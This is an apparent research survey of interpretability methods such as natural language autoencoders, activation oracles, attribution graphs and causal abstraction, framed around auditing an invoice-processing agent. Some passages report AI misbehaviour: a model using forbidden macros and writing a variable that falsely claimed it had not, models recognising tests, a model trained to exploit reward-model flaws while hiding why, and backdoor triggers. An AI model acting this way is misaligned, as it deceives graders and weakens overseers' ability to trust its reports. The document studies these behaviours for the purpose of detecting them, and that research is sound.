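Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into two activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

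h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy.

A direction that merely made the word "mouse" more likely could have had the same effect. A second experiment makes this explanation less plausible. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and a random direction had less effect. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of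 the model.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these edits show a causal link but think the edits show less about the model's beliefs. Adding the direction may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The original state could then be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain answers.

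The strongest confirmation came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before anything in the message plausibly hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

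Another case resembles the invoice agent's. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was given a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. A permission rule would need this kind of information, although we can't tell from one example how often an NLA would provide it.

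### Signs that a model treats a situation as a test

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, we learn little about how it behaves in real use. Developers can check a model's written reasoning for suspicions that it is being tested, but the model may not write them down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for these suspicions in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description at each, and had another language model check whether the description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

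The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

Small grading errors can change these rates substantially because one flagged description out of fifty is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts that contain no real sign. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on ordinary chat.

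Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing the conditions would change the measure. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way. The difference might not matter much for the invoice agent, because either state would be a reason to doubt a clean test result if the agent behaves differently when that state is present.

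The measure also missed cases. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA flagged this suspicion. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even right next to the model's written suspicions.

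### Finding a hidden motive

An auditing game provides a third line of evidence. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model was trained on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding the reason. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover the motive these behaviours shared.

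Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without the NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools such as SAEs. The NLA improved results on a hard task, but most audits still failed. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found. When the agent could search the documents containing the invented research, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing.

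The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on activations from just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, but one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through did not. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents, and it may have drawn on this as well as on the activations. That is harmless in an audit of one model, but a verbalizer shared between vendors would not start with the hidden knowledge of the model it reads.

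### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and check each against the text the model under study had been reading. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

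The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. An independent study, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), found worse results in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judged 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models with the same recipe, and the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved.

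Yet the descriptions were useful. Given only a description, another language model could pick the true continuation of the source text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Šekrst and Geld explain how both results can hold. A description only has to identify an activation for it to be reconstructed, and a false detail can help with that. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor get close to the right activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations better. Lek and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting summaries reconstructed activations about equally well, but their descriptions differed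 in plausibility.

The kind of error matters as much as the error rate to the owner of the invoice agent. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different names, all wrong. A verbalizer that makes this kind of error might correctly report that an invoice contains new bank details but name the wrong supplier.

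These measurements can also count true claims as unsupported, because the judge compares each claim with the text that the model has read. For example, an accurate claim that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit" would count as unsupported because the word is not in the text yet. So the figure of 76% to 93% probably includes some true statements about the model's state. These are the statements that a permission rule needs, but nobody can check them against that text.

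Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that could have led to description z. Since activations and guesses both have length 1, the smallest possible average error for z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, as all four directions do. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative description.

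The revised training also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the copy could have come from either north or east, the text "east or west" is now enough to identify east. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% with almost no loss of usefulness. The other two models also improved, but most claims still failed the check.

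### Asking a question instead

An NLA may describe an invoice at length without mentioning what the agent will do about the bank details. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions, such as "Is the assistant about to change a payee's details?" Researchers train it on activations for which they know the answer, often because they gave the model an instruction that determines it. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, is one such training method. An oracle seems more convenient than an NLA for a permission rule, because the owner can ask every model the same question at the same point.

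The question can also lead the oracle to a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles by training them further on question-and-answer data. Simple wording changes moved the scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also confidently invented explanations. When asked about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one produced a story about memorable brand names. The researchers expect that training on only one narrow set of questions made both problems worse. They find an oracle's inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a story around.

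*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compares a published oracle for Gemma 2 9B with a method that needs no training. In this method, an agent searches 26 million stored activations for ones similar to the target and reads the texts they came from. When both systems listed the main concepts in a passage, 24% to 31% of the oracle's answers repeated an earlier one. In another test, both had to detect whether a particular concept was present, and the negative cases were texts on a related topic that avoided the concept. The agent's AUROC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's, though there were only two to eight negative texts per concept. The owner has to make the same kind of distinction between an agent that is reading about new bank details and one that is about to save them.

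### One verbalizer for several models

The NLAs and oracles described so far each read the model they were copied from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) uses one language model, the verbalizer, to read several others. Each model being read needs its own adapter for each layer. The adapter turns an activation into a series of artificial embeddings, which the verbalizer reads before the question.

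In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to help the frozen verbalizer reproduce the text behind an activation. In the second, the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the verbalizer learn together from about 950,000 questions and answers. A version that uses less compute reuses the extra weights the verbalizer learned with another model and trains only the adapter.

Zhao and colleagues scored answers by how close their meaning was to a reference answer, using a standard measure called BERTScore. Higher is better. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

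| Method | Model that reads the activations | All questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Llama itself | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Qwen3-4B | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, new adapter only | Qwen3-4B | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| LatentQA | Llama itself | 0.370 | 0.408 |
| Activation oracle | Llama itself | 0.362 | 0.397 |

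A model can therefore read another model's activations almost as well as its own. But the source texts were at most 64 tokens long, and the verbalizer still had trouble with fine details. Results on yes-or-no questions can also be misleading. In a control experiment with the activation removed, the trained verbalizer still did fairly well at classification because it had learned what answers usually look like. It did much worse on facts, which it could only get from the activation.

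Kim and colleagues translated activations through their shared space, the Universal Activation Bus, into the space of Qwen2.5-7B, where an unchanged NLA described them. They used texts from the nine categories used for their probes and trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the words of the description. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, while the classifier was right 95.3% of the time on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88.2% to 94.4% on those of the four original models' activations, and 84.9% on those of activations from OLMo, which was added to the Bus later.

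These scores are less impressive than they look. The same kind of classifier reached 79.6% when Kim and colleagues trained and tested it on the original texts, so much of the task needs no access to a model's internals. OLMo's average also includes a near-total failure on sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of the texts, against at least 86% in every other category. The shared probe for sentiment had worked well on OLMo, with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information was in the shared space and was lost at some point during the conversion into words. Five of the nine models that Kim and colleagues screened were not compatible with the Bus, so this method cannot be used on them at all.

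### Words as input to a permission rule

Applying a rule to an English description requires interpreting the description, which usually takes another language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their grader for test awareness difficult to design. It had to count "GPQA-style question", which names a benchmark, as a sign of awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". An invoice agent's description might read "processing a confirmed change of payee details". The owner would want to know who confirmed the change, but the text may not include that. Since the verbalizer's wording is partly random, a second description of the same activation could also lead to a different verdict.

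Descriptions also take a lot of compute to generate. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The owner could run it only on the activations just before the agent calls a payment tool, but would have to choose those points well.

Two activations with the same description may still differ. For the Claude NLAs, the average squared distance between them can be as large as 20% to 40% of the average for two random activations. This share is 1 minus the explained variance. The limit applies to activations within one model. Two models can also do different things with the same information, as the Bus experiment with swapped activations showed.

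Natural-language descriptions may omit some of the information in a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training to set off bad behaviour, may be unable to describe its trigger even when more direct methods can detect it in the model's internals. They call this worry speculative and report that it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far. However, an audit that relies on descriptions would have trouble noticing what the descriptions leave out.

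If a description doesn't mention an edit to bank details, the rule should return *undecided*, and another reading, such as a probe, should decide the case. A description that mentions the owner's confirmation needs the same check, because a verbalizer that invents names could also invent a confirmation, and the rule would then permit the payment.

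## Can a model's computation be translated, and not only its concepts?

A verbalizer's description, like a list of dictionary entries, covers what a model represents at one moment. Two invoice agents could represent a note in almost the same way and still act on it differently because their later layers use the information differently, as the Bus experiment with swapped activations suggested.

A description of the agent's mechanism would also cover what those layers do. Suppose the owner knew that the agent looks for a confirmation before every edit to a payee's details and blocks the edit if there is none. The owner could then predict what the agent would do with a scanned letter or a note in Finnish without running it on either. This only works if the description is true of the network, so researchers need a way to check the description.

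### Testing an algorithm against a network

The usual way to check whether a proposed algorithm describes a network comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written this way. The algorithm describes the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

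Most experiments do this with an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input but set one part to the value it had on a different input, called the source.

Suppose we hypothesise that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing S = a + b and then S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 7), S is 9. Replacing S with 9 in the base run makes the algorithm output 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 when we copy the part that matches S from the source run into the base run. A rival algorithm might add b and c first. Copying its intermediate sum from the source would give 1 + 12 = 13. Both algorithms give the right answer on every ordinary input, so only the intervention distinguishes them.

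The matching part need not be a single neuron. Suppose the network has two neurons in the middle, h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and its output is h₁. The neurons are (6, 0) in the base run and (16, 2) in the source run. Copying h₁ gives 16 and copying h₂ leaves the answer at 6, so neither neuron matches S. But we can recover both quantities from the pair:

S = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

c = (h₁ − h₂) / 2

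In the base run, S and c are both 3. Replacing S with 9 and converting back gives h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 6, and the network outputs 12, as the two-step algorithm predicts. Researchers call such a conversion an alignment map. No alignment map works for the rival algorithm in this network, because the two neurons encode a and b only as a sum, and b + c can't be computed from that sum.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A high score is evidence from a sample of pairs and does not guarantee a match on the others. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a similar definition, in which translating an input and then reasoning about it must give the same result as running the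 model and translating its output. Even a hundred yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check them all.

### Drawing the computation as a graph

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, help to find such an algorithm by showing which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output.

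Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate what the MLP does to an activation, using a few active features at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with an SAE, which learns to reconstruct the activation itself. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers.

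The researchers then put the transcoders in place of the MLPs and run the model on one prompt. They hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they had on that prompt, which leaves a calculation made only of multiplications and additions. The influence of a source s on a target t is therefore

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a is the source's activation and w is the weight of the connection. In a graph for the invoice agent, "new account number" might have an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards "update the payee record", so it adds 2. "No confirmation" might have an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.4, so it takes away 1.2. The graph would show that the missing confirmation held the update back, but not by enough.

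These graphs start out very large. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a common way to prune them, which keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95% of the total effect of all connections. People then group and label what is left, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of this work. Open tools have made the method widely available. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used one, circuit-tracer, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and tracing took from a few seconds to a minute or two. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs.

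The 80% is a threshold for pruning the graph, not the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains. Transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so each graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes feature graphs in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The readable part of such a graph depends on error nodes that nobody has interpreted. Researchers therefore score graphs by how much of the influence runs through features rather than error nodes.

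Transcoders may also imitate some models better than others, which would be awkward for a shared format. The survey cites work by Dunefsky and colleagues in which transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, but it also cites results for Gemma 2 2B in which transcoders did worse than SAEs at all six layers tested.

A graph that holds attention fixed can show that the agent used the owner's instruction, but not why the agent attended to that instruction in a long email thread. If the agent breaks the restriction in long threads because it fails to attend to the instruction, the graph would show only that the instruction had no influence.

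### Comparing graphs from different models

Every model needs its own transcoders, so the nodes in two models' graphs share no labels. Researchers can still run the same procedure on several models and compare the results. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this with three image generators. In FLUX.1[schnell] and the closely related FLUX.1[dev], influence moved from the text part of the model to the image part as the picture took shape. In SD3.5-medium, from another family, the shift went in the same direction but was only half complete late in the process. Edits based on the graphs also worked less cleanly there, and still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures. The study compared conclusions that people had drawn from the graphs, but a permission rule would need the nodes themselves to correspond.

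The comparison is easier between two versions of one model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only how a model's computation changed when its developer trained it to reason at length. In one example, the new features had the largest influence on the word "Wait", where the model starts to reconsider its answer. The owner of the invoice agent could use such a graph to examine a vendor's update, but not to compare two vendors' models, because the method treats the original model as a shared baseline.

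A shared dictionary could supply common nodes, but the same entry may have different effects in different models, as the modest correlation between output scores in SharedSAE suggests. Researchers would still have to trace the connections in each model separately. A graph also describes the computation on only one prompt, so the owner can't use the graph for yesterday's invoice to predict how the agent will handle tomorrow's unless somebody works out which connections stay the same across invoices.

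### Extracting programs

A program covers many inputs at once, which makes it an attractive format for judging unobserved behaviour. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, an early automatic method for translating small recurrent networks into programs. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and sorts its hidden states into clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The rule for updating the hidden state then becomes a small table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that fits the table and writes it in Python.

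MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given only examples of inputs and outputs, and it failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The tasks all involved short lists of integers, and the benchmark excluded any task the networks could not learn perfectly. The networks' hidden states had at most 128 numbers.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to transformers. RASP is a programming language whose instructions mirror a transformer's operations, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging over what they contain. Huang and colleagues first translate the weights into a RASP program, and prove that the translation is exact if the network's normalization steps can be replaced with linear ones. This program is enormous because it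 has a separate variable for every path through the layers. They then remove everything that makes little difference to the output and replace learned matrices with simple instructions, such as "select the positions with the same token".

The exact translation of a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The short program counts how often each character occurs and gives the highest score to the most frequent one. The translation of a one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended as an equivalent three-line program. A shared format needs results like this, where networks of different depth have the same description.

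Another program tracks brackets nested up to four deep and outputs the set of symbols allowed next. It allows an opening bracket when fewer than four are open, a closing bracket when any are open, and the end of the string when none are open. Anyone can apply these conditions to a string the network has never processed.

Decompilation worked only on networks that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, a network handled the longer inputs, and all eight could be turned into short programs. The same was true of nine out of 14 artificial languages. Decompilation failed on all six tasks and languages where no network handled the longer inputs. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the networks, which probably rely on tangled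 shortcuts that have no short program.

That reading is reasonable, but evaluators worry most about models with tangled shortcuts. Huang and colleagues also count a program as successful if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a perfectly safe program could count as a successful translation of an agent that breaks its restriction once in 100,000 requests. The networks were tiny, with at most four layers and activations of at most 256 numbers. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks.

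### Training models to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the network itself easier to translate. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the model badly hurt performance on its task.

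One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list, which needs two. Gao and colleagues inferred that the model should fail on long lists, because more text lowers the average. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among forty tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. When they tested longer lists, the full model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The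 description of the mechanism let them predict a failure they had not yet seen, but the task was very simple and each circuit had taken a person about a day.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models.

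They therefore tried using a sparse model as a stand-in for an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with small maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. The sparse model and bridges were trained to make mixtures of the two models match the ordinary model's predictions. A bridge serves much the same purpose as an adapter, so one readable model could perhaps serve as a shared format for several unreadable ones. The results are preliminary, and each sparse model was trained to match only one ordinary model.

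### The same answers from different mechanisms

Two agents that give the same answers on every test may still need different descriptions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found an example in networks that add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. The networks place the numbers around a circle.

Some networks add the two angles, as one does in reading a clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. Others take the midpoint between the two points and check which slice of the circle it falls in, which is the pizza algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 have their midpoint on the line from the centre towards 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 is on the same line, and both pairs add up to 4. The scores for a candidate answer c are

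clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1. The pizza score shrinks as the two numbers move apart, and reaches zero when they are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

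Trained pizza networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues exposed the weakness by removing circles. With three circles left, a clock network still answered every question correctly and a pizza network answered 91.4% correctly. With one circle left, the pizza network answered only 32.8% correctly, and its errors depended on the distance between the two numbers. The algorithm a network learned depended on design details, such as how much it used attention. Two invoice agents could likewise pass the same tests, then fail on different invoices after their vendors compress the agents to save money.

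*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two kinds of network share an algorithm after all. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and combining groups with different spacings leaves a single answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory. Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. A permission rule based on the less detailed account would treat the two networks as equal and miss the pizza network's trouble with opposite numbers. A rule based on the more detailed account would need a separate version for each network.

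In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share a mechanism without first describing it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If both models work in the same way, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first model than to the second. They score the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the models are indistinguishable by similarity.

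The method was tested on a task in which the model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. Pythia-2.8B matched a Pythia model with 160 million weights, so an explanation of the small model might carry over to one 17 times its size. But the method requires knowing which parts of a model matter for the task, and here that knowledge came from earlier studies of the circuits.

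### When the translation does the work

These methods all depend on a map between the network and a simpler description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, we can match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. Every interchange intervention then succeeds, so success is no evidence of how the network works.

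In the network that added three numbers, the rival algorithm failed because the network had merged a and b into one sum. Sutter and colleagues' proof excludes such cases by assuming that a network's activations are different for every input, so that no information is lost. They show that this assumption almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer that computes with exact numbers. A powerful enough map could then work out a, b and c from the activation, add b and c itself, and choose an activation that makes the remaining layers output 13. The proof also assumes that some activation exists for each possible output.

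An existence proof doesn't show that such a map can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used the task with the two names and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learn the task. Using a flexible map, a neural network of up to eight layers, they matched a simple algorithm for the task to models whose weights were still random, with 100% accuracy. Those models can't have been following the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

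The same thing could go wrong with the invoice agent. Its activations contain most of the email, including whether the owner has replied. A powerful encoder could recover the email from the activations, itself determine whether the edit has been confirmed, and output "no confirmation". The rule would then seem to describe an agent that checks for confirmation, even if the agent never does.

The natural response is to limit how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. Most work on causal abstraction already uses such maps. But there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts in ways that a linear map cannot separate, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide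 how much complexity to allow. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may perform part of the computation.

Testing on new material catches some of the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down. An adapter for the invoice agent should still work on suppliers, banks and wording that were not used to fit it. This new material has to differ in kind from the fitting material, because Sutter and colleagues also found flexible maps that carried over to new examples of a familiar type.

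A shared format must therefore set the same limit on the adapter for every vendor. Otherwise, a vendor with a more powerful adapter could make a careless agent look careful. The adapters in SharedSAE and the Universal Activation Bus are fairly restricted because the parts fitted to each model are mostly linear, but a verbalizer could do a great deal of reasoning that the agent never did.

An evaluator can also fit the same adapter to an untrained copy of the agent. If the translated "no confirmation" entry is just as accurate there, the adapter is computing it from the text. Another check is to change that entry to "confirmed", decode the result back into the trained agent, and see whether the agent now makes the edit. An agent that ignores confirmations should behave as before, provided the decoder is as restricted as the encoder and cannot produce whatever activation leads to a payment.

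## What prevents a common representation across architectures?

If every vendor has to use an equally simple adapter, a shared format can only work when the vendors' models already organise information in similar ways. A rotation can line up one model's activations with another's, but it can't add a distinction that is missing from the first model's activations. Researchers disagree about how similar separately trained models become.

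### Do models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. A photograph and its caption record the same event, so a network that learns enough from photographs should represent the event the same way as one that learns enough from captions. They expect this convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

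Two models' activations have different lengths and coordinates, so researchers compare which items each model treats as similar. They usually take the inner product of two activations as the similarity, list each item's k nearest neighbours in both models, and compute

mutual k-nearest-neighbour score = average over items of (neighbours on both lists) / k

If two models each list the ten invoices most like a given one, and four appear on both lists, the score for that invoice is 0.4. Two unrelated models would score about k/n if each listed k items from a collection of n.

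Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with image models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models were more similar to the image models, but the highest similarity score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

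Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity measures give unrelated activations a score above zero, and that this score rises with the width of the activations. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because two 30-layer models have 900 pairs, and one pair may score well by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, recalculated the scores, and counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled result. The apparent convergence of whole spaces largely disappeared, but the similarity between nearest neighbours remained. Different models therefore seem to have the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

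In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned how much the agreement about neighbours means. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, so two models may both pick a car as the neighbour of another car because nothing in the collection is closer. In a larger collection, the image model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection. The two models therefore share broad categories but differ in the detail within them.

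Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer became more similar to image models as their reasoning scores improved. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions explain part of this. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to an image model was 0.46 on Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when Herbst and colleagues shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. These results are a good answer to the finding about reasoning scores, but they also come from 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so the finding that agreement falls in large collections still stands.

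The dispute matters less for two invoice agents that both read text. Koepke and colleagues found scores of 0.35 to 0.62 between models of the same type in the enlarged collections. Six language models from different developers also ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. An agent that reads scanned letters with a separate image model is a harder case.

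Even between language models, fine distinctions carry over less well than broad ones. The Universal Activation Bus matched texts almost perfectly, but on a varied collection. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on 3,600 texts from their nine behavioural categories, many of them close in meaning, the share matched correctly between OLMo and another model fell from over 99% to between 61% and 69%, though the right text was usually still among the ten nearest. A permission rule has to separate a note that requests new bank details from one that confirms them, and those two notes would be close together in any shared representation space.

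### What a proof of convergence requires

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which convergence is certain. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by giving similar representations to two related inputs while keeping the representations as a whole spread out. Let z be a state of the world and gₘ(z) the way model m observes it, for example as a photograph or a sentence. If the training pairs of all the models link the same world states, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then every fully trained model fₘ satisfies

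fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z)

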